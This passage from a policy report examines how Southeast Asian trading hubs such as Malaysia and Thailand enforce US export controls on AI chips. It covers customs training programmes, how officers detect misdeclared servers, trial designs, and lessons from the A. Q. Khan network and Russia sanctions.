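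That reply works well for companies that choose to buy the chips, but less well for a customs service, which has bought nothing. The threat of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion goes beyond a condition of sale, because the restrictions could hurt Malaysian businesses that have nothing to do with chips, such as furniture makers. On 1 December, Anwar also rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing and producing chips in Malaysia, which is a separate question from who may use Nvidia's chips.

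Frequent rule changes are another grievance. Within two years, the US government announced worldwide licensing, declined to enforce it, and then imposed licence requirements on five countries with three days' notice. A company that planned a data centre in 2025 could not have known which rules would apply when the centre opened. Operators serving large Chinese customers had 90 days to obtain a licence, but in late November they still had no clear guidance on how to apply, according to The Thaiger. Malaysia's trade ministry was also waiting for clarification.

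BIS has to change its rules when companies find ways around them, as Nvidia did with the first limits. Such workarounds explain some of the changes, but not why Washington left a rule unenforced for eighteen months. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* recounts that data centres spread during that period in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. The United States now wants to restrict that business.

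The hubs could also point to the nearly 900,000 advanced chips that BIS approved for Chinese companies, although their ministers seem to have avoided doing so in public. The United States was prepared to earn a fee from sales to China while it asked Malaysia to turn Chinese customers away. The hubs might ask why Malaysian officers should spend their time looking for chips that the United States considers safe enough to sell to China, or why it approved so many if it considers them too dangerous for China to have.

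Washington's best answer is that a licence lets it choose the chips, the buyers and the quantities. BIS approved H200s but not the faster Blackwell chips, and it required buyers to screen their own customers. Smuggling evades those limits, which justifies stopping the Blackwell rack that went from Malaysia to Shanghai, even though BIS has approved other chips for sale. The argument is a less convincing reason to stop a Chinese company from renting H200s in Johor, where American and Malaysian inspectors could still reach the machines. Large rentals of this kind now need a licence, and the hubs will be able to see whether BIS approves them as readily as it approved sales to China.

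## What evaluations of training and capacity-building show

A hub government that has decided to enforce its rules still needs officers who can recognise a restricted server. Foreign donors have offered training for this sort of work for more than twenty years, and it probably helps officers spot goods they would otherwise let through. But evaluations of the main American programme, none of which is about AI chips, have counted the countries it helped and the courses and equipment it delivered, not the illicit shipments officers stopped.

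### What the programmes do

The State Department runs the main American programme, Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS). According to *Export Control and Related Border Security*, a description by the president's budget office (OMB), EXBS trains border and law enforcement officers to detect, investigate and prosecute illicit transfers. It also provides equipment for screening cargo, helps governments set up licensing authorities, and teaches companies what the rules require. Its purpose is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the illicit trade in conventional weapons. AI chips for a Chinese shopping site fit that purpose only loosely, as they do Malaysia's permit rule.

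In a hub such as Malaysia, a full assistance package might start with lawyers who help the trade ministry draft a control list and a legal power to hold cargo in transit. Instructors would then teach customs officers to recognise the listed goods and to choose which consignments to inspect based on risk. Donors might add scanners and software for checking export declarations against the ministry's permits. Outreach to industry also matters because freight forwarders see many more shipments than customs officers open and can report unusual orders.

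Much of the work involves sending experts abroad for short visits. CRDF Global, an American nonprofit, won a two-year EXBS award of $2.25 million to supply 24 specialists in law, licensing, enforcement and industry outreach. It expected to reach more than two dozen countries, with Southeast Asia among the priority regions. That comes to less than $50,000 per country per year, which would pay for a few workshops and a review of a draft law but not for a resident adviser. EXBS has other contractors, so its total spending on any one country may be higher.

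The World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body to which most customs services belong, has a Strategic Trade Control Enforcement programme that concentrates on front-line officers and their trainers. The European Union's Partner-to-Partner programme sends officials and experts from member states to help other governments with their laws, licensing and enforcement. Like EXBS, both programmes grew out of concern about weapons, so their standard material deals mainly with nuclear, chemical, biological and missile-related goods.

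### What an officer has to learn about AI servers

Customs officers usually see the paperwork before the cargo. The declaration includes a tariff code from the Harmonized System, the international classification that customs services use. AI servers share the broad heading 8471 with laptops and other complete computers. A false description can move them to a different heading, such as 8473, which covers computer parts. A shipper declared 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport as "computer components", and an officer who searched only for complete computers could easily have missed them.

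The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Advancing ASEAN Customs Modernization, Enforcement Cooperation, and Public-Private Cooperation* (2026) says that Southeast Asian countries sometimes assign different customs codes to the same goods, and recommends training officers to fix this. The council represents American companies, which mainly want fewer delays, but consistent codes would also help investigators match one country's server exports with another's imports.

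Weight and value are better clues. Malaysian customs valued the 30 servers it seized in October 2026 at about $400,000 each. A typical server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so a machine of that weight and price is worth roughly $3,000 per kilogram, far more than ordinary computer cases, cables and power supplies. If a shipper declares a high value for "components", an officer can ask which components cost so much, and if the declared value is low, why anyone would pay to fly such heavy, cheap goods across Asia. But Malaysia exports a lot of legitimate processors and memory, some of them worth more per kilogram than a server, so checking only value and weight would flag many innocent shipments.

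Once the box is open, the officer needs the chip's model number, but the label on a server often shows the server builder's own model instead. Officers therefore need a list that shows which chips each server model contains and whether the law covers them, so that they don't have to calculate a chip's processing performance in the warehouse. Someone has to keep the list current because Nvidia releases new products almost every year.

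Officers also need to know whom to call before the next flight leaves. The trade ministry can check whether a permit exists. The server builder can look up the serial number and find the original buyer, as Gigabyte did after its rack turned up in Shanghai. A US export control officer may know whether the buyer is already under suspicion. Calling the builder could be the most useful step, since it might reveal that someone had promised to keep the server in Johor, but the builder must have agreed in advance to answer within hours.

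An experienced officer could probably learn all this in a day or two. Nuclear goods are harder because officers have to recognise special valves, pumps and metals that look like ordinary industrial supplies. Some Malaysian officers can evidently identify AI servers already. After the seizures in June and October, successive customs directors at the airport said that re-exporting the servers required a permit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* and Boston 25 News' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Their officers had connected the hardware with a fairly new rule. Neither director mentioned a course, so we can't tell from the seizures whether foreign training helped.

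### What a course cannot supply

Training does not give officers the legal power to act. The weapons condition in Malaysia's permit rule and the narrow scope of Thailand's licensing would limit what even the best-trained team could do. Foreign lawyers can help draft a better rule, but the minister and parliament must be willing to adopt it.

The officer also needs information from outside the airport, such as what a front company told Super Micro about the end user and who Nvidia's Malaysian buyers are. Practice with model numbers won't provide it.

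Officers then need their superiors' backing to delay cargo. An officer who holds a legitimate shipment for two days has to explain the delay when the forwarder complains, but if the officer lets a smuggled server through, probably nobody will ever know. In the same paper that calls for training on tariff codes, the US-ASEAN Business Council also asks governments to "reduce unnecessary customs inspection checks on transit or transshipment goods", but officers can't know which checks are unnecessary until they have inspected the goods.

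These obstacles multiply. Suppose officers recognise half of the restricted servers they see, the law and their superiors let them hold 40% of those, and investigators trace the owner in half of those cases. The chance that a server in front of an officer leads to a traced owner is then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

Training that raised recognition from 50% to 90% would increase this to 18%. Without training, a clearer law and firm instructions might raise the share that officers can hold from 40% to 90% and increase the result to about 23%. Doing both would increase it to about 41%. The figures are invented, but they show why the same course could achieve a lot in one hub and very little in another.

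### The 2004 rating of EXBS

The most favourable official assessment of EXBS is more than twenty years old. The White House's *Export Control Assistance* records that the president's budget office rated the programme "effective" in 2004, the highest grade in the system it then used for federal programmes. On the questions reviewers answered, EXBS scored 100% for purpose, planning and management, and 80% for results.

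On results, EXBS lost points on only one question, which asked whether it performed well compared with similar programmes. Reviewers marked the question not applicable because they knew of no comparable programme, so the rating did not compare recipients with countries that had received different help or none. Much of the supporting evidence also came from the State Department's own plans and reports.

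The reviewers' main measure of success was the number of partner countries whose export control systems met international standards. The University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security began assessing those systems in 2003, with repeat assessments planned every other year. Using outside assessors was a strength because the State Department wasn't judging the countries it had trained. But the assessors evaluated laws and institutions, which can improve without any change in the number of illicit shipments. The remaining measures concerned efficiency, such as how quickly equipment arrived and how much each course cost.

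The State Department's EXBS program called a country a graduate once it met the program's standards and no longer needed help. The department listed twelve graduates for 2004 to 2007, including Poland, Hungary, Cyprus and Malta. All twelve joined the European Union in 2004 or 2007. EU members must apply the Union's rules on goods with military uses, so these governments had a powerful reason to reform their controls even without American training. EXBS may well have helped them do so faster or better. To measure how much it helped, an evaluator would have needed to compare them with similar countries that were also preparing to join but received no American help.

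Malaysia and Thailand have no comparable incentive, so the European graduates are a poor guide to what training would achieve there. The 2004 reviewers credited the programme with substantial progress in Thailand and the UAE, but Thailand did not start licensing even the most sensitive goods until 2026. Officers may have learned useful skills in the meantime, but the progress reported in 2004 did not mean that licensing would begin soon.

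Later targets concerned the programme's size more than its effects. In 2006 the State Department set out to double the number of partner countries and cut delivery times by two months. By the 2007 fiscal year it had added 12 countries and stopped tracking delivery times. The programme's managers seemed to understand that a host country's willingness mattered. When a country showed a lack of commitment, they could recommend withholding the money or spending it elsewhere.

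### Donated equipment and the search for a measure

Equipment is easier to evaluate than training because an auditor can inspect it. In an audit that appears to date from 2015, the State Department's inspector general recommended that EXBS advisers monitor the end use of donated equipment, as departmental policy already required. Advisers had presumably not been doing this consistently, although the programme teaches other governments to do end-use checks. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation as implemented.

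Even perfect monitoring would show only that a scanner was still at the port and working. To judge whether the scanner was worth buying, an evaluator would also need to know what officers found with it and what they would have found by opening boxes at random.

In 2024 the EXBS programme asked students at American University in Washington how to measure border security. For their report, *How to Measure Effective Border Security* (Caune, Flynn and colleagues, 2024), they reviewed practices from more than 46 countries and spoke to eleven experts from the US government, universities and business. The report did not evaluate EXBS or test whether its courses worked. One expert, from an American national laboratory, said that no single measure of success exists. The students found relatively few public reports on Southeast Asia, so many of their examples came from the United States and Europe.

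The students recommended a mix of measures, including the number of illicit shipments officers intercept, the World Customs Organization's performance indicators, and countries' reports on how they carry out UN obligations. They warned that these reports may be untruthful. They concluded that many governments lack the political will and the staff to carry out reforms, and that corruption can make even well-designed procedures useless. Their report is a sensible survey by six undergraduates, but EXBS still needed it twenty years after being rated "effective", which suggests that the program had never settled on a good measure of results.

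Part of the difficulty is that each measure leaves a different question open:

| What an evaluator could count | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Officers trained, scanners donated | The programme delivered what it paid for | Whether officers can recognise a server |
| Scores on a practical test | Officers have the skill | Whether they use it at work |
| Holds, seizures and prosecutions | Officers act on what they find | How many shipments they miss |
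| Share of randomly opened consignments that contain smuggled servers | Whether smuggling through this hub has fallen | Whether smugglers have moved to another hub |

Evaluators call the first row outputs and the last row an outcome. Seizures fall in between, since a rise in them is ambiguous. The University of Georgia's assessments don't fit neatly into any row, because a country can meet international standards without having tested its officers or opened cargo at random. Programme managers have good reasons to report outputs, which are easy to count and available before the next budget request. But the outputs would be the same whether the trained officers went back to inspecting servers or moved to a desk job in another ministry.

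### Whether capacity or willingness matters more

Country scores seem to offer a way to compare the hubs, and the best known for strategic trade is the Peddling Peril Index. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2021), at the Institute for Science and International Security, ranked 200 countries, territories and other entities by their ability to control strategic goods and their success in doing so. The index covers transit and transshipment as well as exports. Caune and colleagues describe the scoring as based on a country's international commitments, laws, ability to monitor and detect illicit trade, and adequacy of enforcement.

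This helps identify what a country lacks, but combining these things in one score makes it hard to separate capacity from willingness. A hub could gain points for passing a model law it never used, or for giving new powers to officers who had always wanted to stop suspicious cargo. If EXBS partners rose in the rankings, an evaluator would also have to check whether the State Department had chosen countries that were about to reform anyway.

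Large statistical studies of illicit trade are fairly rare, partly because smugglers don't disclose their shipments. *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways* (Starks 2024) assembled more than 800 cases from US enforcement documents covering 2007 to 2022. Each case records the goods, the countries they passed through and the final destination. Starks turned the cases into a network of countries and used a statistical model to test which characteristics made an illicit link between two countries more likely.

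Economic globalisation and geographical closeness both affected how likely a country was to be involved in illicit transfers of goods with civilian and military uses. Starks found mixed evidence that countries belonging to more of the international export control groups were more likely to receive such goods. Members tend to have advanced industries that want controlled technology, and their governments may cooperate more with American investigators, which would bring more cases to light. These are more likely explanations than membership itself attracting smugglers.

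The study doesn't settle whether capacity or willingness matters more, because it measures neither directly. A government can join an export control group for diplomatic reasons without giving its customs service more officers. The data also include only cases that American authorities found and made public, so a country with weak controls and little contact with them could have few recorded cases. The globalisation result does suggest that a busy trading hub will attract diversion for reasons that training can't change.

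The history of individual laws shows more clearly why governments act. In 2004 investigators exposed a factory near Kuala Lumpur that had made parts for Libya's nuclear programme as part of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act six years later. The law offered the country little security benefit and put some trade at risk. Malaysia seems to have passed it mainly because a new prime minister wanted better relations with the United States and expected political and economic benefits in return. Training could help Malaysia apply the law, but it would not have given the government a reason to pass it.

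Willingness therefore seems to matter more for whether and when a hub adopts a law, while capacity matters more for how well officers can apply it. This judgement rests on the histories of a few countries. A hub with a strong law and poorly trained officers could still benefit more from a training course than from another diplomatic visit. Malaysia may now be closer to that position than it was in 2004, although the doubts about its permit rule remain.

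### Money and staff in 2025 and 2026

EXBS is small for a programme that works worldwide. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, which tracks federal spending approvals, lists $41.0 million for EXBS in one account available for fiscal 2025 and 2026, up from $18.6 million in the previous approval. The $22.4 million increase accounts for most of the $32.4 million the budget office had just added to the account. EXBS may also receive money from other accounts, so this may not be its full budget, and the listing does not show how much went to Southeast Asia.

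The United States has been more willing to pay for its own investigators than for training foreign ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $106 million and 226 new positions to hire enforcement agents at home and more than double the number of export control officers abroad. The $106 million was about two and a half times the EXBS figure, though Congress gave BIS much less than it requested overall. American officers answer to Washington, but Malaysian officers are far more numerous and don't need a host government's consent to inspect shipments.

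Funding for foreign partners may shrink. EXBS draws on a larger State Department account for nonproliferation, counterterrorism and mine clearance. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requested $745 million for that account in fiscal 2027, down from $870 million in each of the two previous years. Of this, $290 million would go to arms control and nonproliferation. The department plans to shift some of the money towards helping partners keep American AI, semiconductors and other technology from China, partly through stronger export controls. AI chips could get more attention even if the total falls.

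The nonproliferation section of the State Department's budget request gives no separate budget or staffing figure for the Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme, and mentions no course on AI chips for officers in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam or Indonesia. Such training may still exist, because agencies often announce workshops only locally or not at all. The department merged offices and cut staff in 2025, which makes it harder to tell how many people still work on the programme.

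Congress set aside $13 million in fiscal 2026 for an AI safety and security initiative in the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, according to an explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. The statement does not explain what the initiative will do. It also includes a request that the department brief Congress on how it evaluates a separate fund for countering Chinese influence, including whether it could build a system for measuring the fund's impact. That fund provides another $25 million to the account that supports EXBS, so Congress could eventually learn something about export control training if the department makes a serious attempt to measure the fund's impact.

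### How quickly training wears off

When trained officers change jobs, the inspection team loses their knowledge. If a share *r* of trained officers leaves the team each year, the share remaining after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. With a quarter leaving each year, a team of 40 trained officers would have about 30 left after one year and 17 after three. The customs service would have to train ten replacements every year to keep the team at full strength.

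The hubs don't seem to publish turnover figures for their cargo inspectors, so the right value of *r* is unknown. Customs services often move officers between posts because an inspector who stays at one warehouse for years has more time to form corrupt relationships with the firms there. The arrests of customs officers around Kuala Lumpur airport show why Malaysia might want to do this. A hub may therefore have to accept some loss of expertise to limit bribery.

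One-off visits by foreign experts are poorly suited to these conditions. A lesson on AI servers in the national customs academy's basic course would reach every new officer, and a local instructor could update it when new chips came out. A good list of server models and a staffed telephone line would help even more, because even a newly arrived officer could use them. Foreign donors could fund all of these, but they would have fewer trained officers to report each year.

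Officers who stay can also lose the skill if they don't use it. An inspector who takes the course and then sees no AI server for two years will probably remember that some AI servers are restricted but forget which models. Short refresher exercises with real hardware would help, and would show managers how much their officers had forgotten.

### What a convincing trial would measure

A donor could test whether a two-day course helps officers find AI servers by persuading customs services in two or three hubs to divide their inspection teams at random. Half the teams would be trained now and the other half a year later. Both halves would see similar cargo in the meantime, and every team would eventually take the course. The trained and untrained teams should work at different airports or terminals if possible, because officers who work together will share what they have learned.

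The best direct test of training would be to send harmless test consignments through the hub with the cooperation of senior customs officials. Each would contain a server, perhaps a broken one, under a false description, and the inspectors would not know which consignments were tests. If untrained teams found half of the servers they inspected and trained teams found 80%, about 40 test consignments per group would give evaluators a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Evaluators would need more consignments if officers on the same team tended to make the same mistakes.

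Measuring the course's effect on real smuggling would be much harder. If the course halved the share of consignments containing smuggled servers from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, evaluators would have to open roughly 47,000 randomly chosen consignments in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Few customs services would agree to that. Hidden tests are a reasonable substitute for measuring skill, but they can't show whether the course deters smugglers.

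A better trial would also test support other than training. One group of teams could receive only the course, a second only a direct phone line to the server builders and written permission to hold a suspicious shipment for 24 hours, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the second group did nearly as well as the third, donors would have reason to spend less on instructors.

Evaluators should keep following each test consignment after an officer finds it. They could record how long the trade ministry takes to reply, whether the server builder identifies the buyer, and whether a supervisor orders the cargo released. They would also need to repeat the tests after one and two years to see how much of the improvement had lasted. In addition, they would need to watch for a sudden rise in server re-exports from neighbouring hubs.

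## What happened when hubs were pressed to tighten

Nobody seems to have run a trial of this kind. The closest substitute is to compare trade through a hub before and after foreign governments pressed it to tighten its controls. Researchers can do this fairly well for Western goods reaching Russia, but only roughly for nuclear parts and AI chips. The comparison has to cover other routes too, because a fall in one hub's trade may only mean that the goods took another route.

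### Malaysia and Dubai after the Khan network

In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port on its way from Dubai to Libya. It carried thousands of parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, made at a factory near Kuala Lumpur that supplied A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. The network's middleman, B. S. A. Tahir, used a computer company in Dubai as a front. Malaysian police accepted that the factory's managers thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysia had no general export control law under which to charge the factory. It detained Tahir under a security law in 2004 and released him in 2008 without a trial.

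In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to control exports that could help build weapons of mass destruction. Singapore had already passed such a law in 2002. The UAE followed in 2007, Malaysia in 2010 and Thailand in 2019. Unlike Thailand, Malaysia had been embarrassed by a centrifuge factory on its territory, which may partly explain why it acted nine years sooner.

American pressure probably helped as well. In February 2007 BIS proposed stricter licensing for countries with a high risk of diversion, and many observers expected the UAE to be among them. The UAE passed its export control law that August, and BIS never adopted the proposal. But the UAE also wanted American help with nuclear power, and secured it in an agreement that took effect in December 2009. UN sanctions on Iran, one of Dubai's main trading partners, were tightening in the same years. In Malaysia,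 the lower house of parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before the prime minister met President Obama in Washington.

Enforcement took longer still. In 2009 the UAE set up a committee to apply its law, and in 2010 officials said they had closed about 40 companies over dealings with Iran. In March 2011, soon after Malaysia's act took effect, police seized suspected nuclear-related parts from a ship sailing from China to Iran. Both governments made some use of their new powers, but nobody knows whether illicit nuclear trade fell, because nobody counted it before the laws. Even the roughly 800 American enforcement cases that Starks collected begin only in 2007.

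Like AI servers, nuclear parts are specialised and fairly rare. But almost every government agrees that Libya should not have had centrifuges, and the UN had required states to control them. Governments have no such agreement about a server for a Chinese shopping site. However, Malaysia has already done the slowest part, which was passing a law. That took six years after the Khan scandal, but in July 2025 its trade ministry used that law to announce a permit rule for AI chips with immediate effect.

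### Western goods on the way to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned exports of many goods to Russia, from semiconductors to luxury cars. Russian importers turned to sellers in China, Türkiye, the UAE and Hong Kong, and to Russia's neighbours in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan were especially convenient because they belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods cross the border with few checks.

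The most detailed study of that route comes from Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*. They used monthly EU and British export records from January 2017 to December 2023, broken down into several thousand products. A rise in exports to Kazakhstan could simply reflect a boom there, so they compared sanctioned goods with other goods, and these three countries with the rest of the world:

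extra growth = (sanctioned − other goods, in the three countries) − (sanctioned − other goods, elsewhere)

Exports of the main types of sanctioned goods to the three countries grew about 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. As a hypothetical example of this measure, if exports to the three countries grew by 70% for sanctioned goods and 40% for others, while both grew by 5% elsewhere, the extra growth would be 30 percentage points. New routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

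Many of the goods never reached the country named on their export papers. Chupilkin and colleagues compared the exports that EU countries recorded to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with the imports that those three countries recorded from the EU. The two figures roughly matched until 2021. In 2022 and 2023, recorded exports exceeded recorded imports by more than $2 billion a year, probably because lorries crossing Russia unloaded there. For one group of engine parts, recorded imports fell from 95% of recorded exports to 17% in a single year.

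But the route replaced only a small part of what Russia had lost. The increase in exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries, including goods lost in transit, was less than 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia. The share was much higher for some products, at over half for more than 450 of them and well over 100% for laptops. AI servers are a single type of product, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how many would be rerouted.

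The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023. The gap between recorded exports and imports then narrowed for dual-use goods compared with goods not under sanctions. This is fairly good evidence that the rule reduced one method of diversion, because the improvement did not extend to industrial or luxury goods. It is less clear how much of the trade stopped and how much took a longer route. American threats against middlemen were also growing during 2023.

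These methods would be hard to apply to AI servers, which share a customs heading with ordinary computers. A mismatch between Taiwan's exports and Malaysia's imports could mean servers went missing, or just that they were waiting in a free trade zone.

### How much trade was lost and how much moved

Researchers have to add up exports to Russia from all countries to tell whether trade fell or only changed route. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024) totals machinery and electronics exports from 40 countries, 26 of which had imposed sanctions.

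| Average monthly exports of sanctioned technology to Russia | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| From countries with sanctions | $2.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| From countries without sanctions | $2.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Total | $4.8 billion | $3.5 billion |

Countries with sanctions sold Russia $2.1 billion less a month and the others sold it $0.8 billion more, so the total fell by 27% and Russia replaced a little under 40% of the loss. Prices had risen, so it probably replaced a smaller share of the quantity. Egorov, Korovkin, Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found a similar result in Russian customs data. Imports of banned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55%, while total imports of those goods fell by 27% through 2023.

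*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) does not appear to contradict this. EU exports of embargoed goods to Russia fell by 73%, and by 93% for the goods most useful in weapons. Ito reports that countries friendly to Russia offset half of the EU's reduction in 2022 and almost all of it in 2023, but these figures compare each year with the one before. The 2023 figure therefore appears to mean that the friendly countries made up for that year's further fall, not for everything Russia had lost since 2021.

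Ito also tested whether the friendly countries were passing on European goods or selling their own. If Türkiye imported 1% more of a product from the EU, its exports of that product to Russia rose by only about 0.03%. Results for the other countries were similarly small, which suggests that Russia mostly found new suppliers. The test misses goods lost in transit, because a country cannot record the re-export of something it never imported. The results still support the view that China's own factories replaced more of the lost trade than the small hubs did.

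China cannot find substitutes for AI chips to the same extent. Russia could replace German machine tools with Chinese ones, but China is itself the restricted country, and its AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's. A successful crackdown on chip diversion might therefore cause China a larger lasting loss than the sanctions caused Russia. It would also leave Chinese buyers willing to pay more for a new route.

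Hub governments had little reason to stop the Russian trade. Additional Western exports to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan were worth 8% to 11% of those countries' GDP in 2022, according to Chupilkin and colleagues. *A game of cat and mouse*, by the Polish research institute OSW, concludes that governments outside the sanctions coalition typically acted only when its members pressured them.

Companies in the same hub also behaved differently from one another. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2025) found that Turkish firms sharply increased their exports to Russia, charged more and asked for cash in advance. The Turkish subsidiaries of Western multinationals increased their exports to Russia much less, if at all, and gave up an estimated $230 million a year in revenue. The subsidiaries faced the same Turkish laws and customs officers but had more to lose in Western markets.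 Similarly, an American cloud company's subsidiary in Johor probably has more reason to guard its servers than a small local reseller.

### The threat to foreign banks

In December 2023 the United States gave its Treasury Department the power to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military suppliers, including by cutting them off from the American financial system. Such measures are called secondary sanctions because they apply to companies outside the countries that imposed the original restrictions. *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that banks in Türkiye, China, the UAE and Central Asia soon began to delay or refuse Russian payments.

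Trade fell within months, although the Treasury had not punished a bank under the new power by late May 2024. The table combines figures from Kasyanchuk's *Secondary sanctions & Russia’s falling imports*, Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, and OSW's *Russia’s weak spot* (2024).

| Trade with Russia | Period in 2024 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
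| All exports from Türkiye | January to March | Down by a third |
| Machinery, vehicles and instruments from Kazakhstan | January to March | Down 57% |
| The same goods from Hong Kong | January to March | Down 32% |
| All exports from Kyrgyzstan | January to March | Up 0.7% |
| All exports from Türkiye | January to July | Down about 20% |
| All exports from China | March | Down 14% |
| All exports from China | August | Up 10% |
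| Total Russian imports | January to April | Down 10% |
| Total Russian imports | January to August | Down about 8% |

Some trade shifted to other countries. Exports to Russia from Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose in the first half of 2024, although these countries supplied only a small share of Russia's imports. Turkish figures for dual-use goods are a better test of whether trade was rerouted, because they cover exports to both Russia and its neighbours. Those exports fell by 40%, to $93 million, in the first quarter. They would not have fallen so far if Turkish firms had merely rerouted the goods through Kazakhstan or Georgia.

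Other factors may also have contributed to the fall. Russia's central bank also pointed to high interest rates, a weak rouble and importers' large stocks. According to Re:Russia (2024), imports had been high in 2023, which makes the following year look worse, and they began to recover in mid-2024, largely in line with the rouble. But a weak rouble would explain a general fall better than it explains the difference between Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and the reports of refused payments fit the timing closely. The threat therefore seems likely to have caused a substantial part of the early fall, but the trade figures do not show how much.

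Banks were unusually easy to deter because a large Chinese or Turkish bank earns little from Russia compared with what it would lose without dollars, and it already employs people to check its customers. Chupilkin and colleagues found a similar pattern before December 2023, when trade through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan grew less for products that exporters usually sell with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay that requires checks on the customer.

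Firms that fear sanctions also tend to give up lawful trade. *Risk of Sanctions*, a working paper on trade with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, estimates that trade fell many months before new restrictions applied to it. Trade also fell in goods that seemed as if they might be sanctioned but never were.

The effect weakened as traders adapted. Smaller banks near the Chinese border took over some payments from large banks, and Russian firms opened accounts through subsidiaries in other countries. These methods cost more and took longer, so the threat still hindered trade. By 2025, however, exports of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia were rising again, according to a report described in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*.

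Washington has also made little use of its rules aimed at foreign banks. It has listed only one bank under them, according to UK Defence Journal's *Western sanctions credibility damaged expert warns*. Mihkel Märtens, who wrote a report on the subject for the Center for European Policy Analysis, told the outlet that the gap between Washington's powers and its use of them was eroding deterrence.

### AI chips before and after Malaysia's permit

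Malaysia came under pressure well before it introduced its AI chip permit. In March 2025 its trade minister said Washington wanted to be sure that Nvidia chips reached Malaysian data centres and stayed there. Malaysia's government set up a task force to tighten its oversight of the industry, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'* reports. In early July, news leaked of a draft American rule restricting chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Malaysia announced the permit about ten days later.

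The timing suggests Malaysia was trying to prevent the American rule. Analysts at MIDF, a Malaysian investment bank, hoped the permit would "placate the US" and expected it to have no effect on local data centres, according to The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*. The ministry may also have already been preparing the permit, because its task force had been working since March. Thailand faced the same draft rule but introduced no comparable permit.

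Diversion through Malaysia seems to have continued after the permit requirement began in July 2025, but the known and alleged cases are not enough to tell whether it grew or shrank. The earlier cases include Earthmade's shipments and the servers from Aperia. After the requirement began, a Malaysian customer received the Gigabyte rack that turned up in Shanghai, and customs seized 102 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport.

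There is no good evidence that Malaysia's permit pushed smugglers into Thailand. The Bangkok firm the press has linked to the Super Micro case would have received its servers in 2024 and early 2025, before Malaysia acted. Prosecutors had also described a plan to ship chips through Thailand in another case. Smugglers may have moved there later, even if no such case has reached court yet.

Import figures would not settle the question either, because Thailand's chip imports would probably have risen anyway. Thailand received 36 data centre applications worth more than 728 billion baht in 2025, according to The Thaiger. Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth* reports that Malaysia was meanwhile slowing the growth of its data centres because of power and water shortages. A builder who could not get electricity in Johor might have moved to Thailand for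 that reason alone.

Some buyers of chips smuggled through Malaysia may have switched to renting chips there instead. The permit covered only chips leaving or passing through the country, so a Chinese company could still use chips in a Malaysian data centre. Washington also stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule two months before the permit and began to approve H200 sales to China five months after it. Any of these changes could have affected demand for smuggled chips more than the permit did.

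### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

The American licence rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 had a much faster effect. Within a week, Nvidia had told Dell, Super Micro and other partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to people cited in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment.

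The halt went further than the rule required, since BIS can grant licences, but a supplier that does not know how to apply for one has good reason to wait. The Rakyat Post reported that Malaysian officials said the country's AI investments were still on track because the large American cloud companies were exempt. But shares in YTL Power, a local firm, fell 10.4% on 26 November, while the main Malaysian index rose.

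Banks reacted even sooner. Asia-Pacific data centre companies had borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often with customer contracts as security, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. Such a contract may be worth much less if the customer is Chinese and the borrower needs an American licence to serve it. The table shows the main loans reported in NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* and The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*.

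| Borrower and location | Loan | Chinese customer named | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders delayed |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | None | Search for more lenders stalled; no money drawn |
| PaleBlueDot, South Korea | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Lenders asking whether it needs a licence |
| Aolani, Malaysia | $480 million | ByteDance | Work on the loan stopped |
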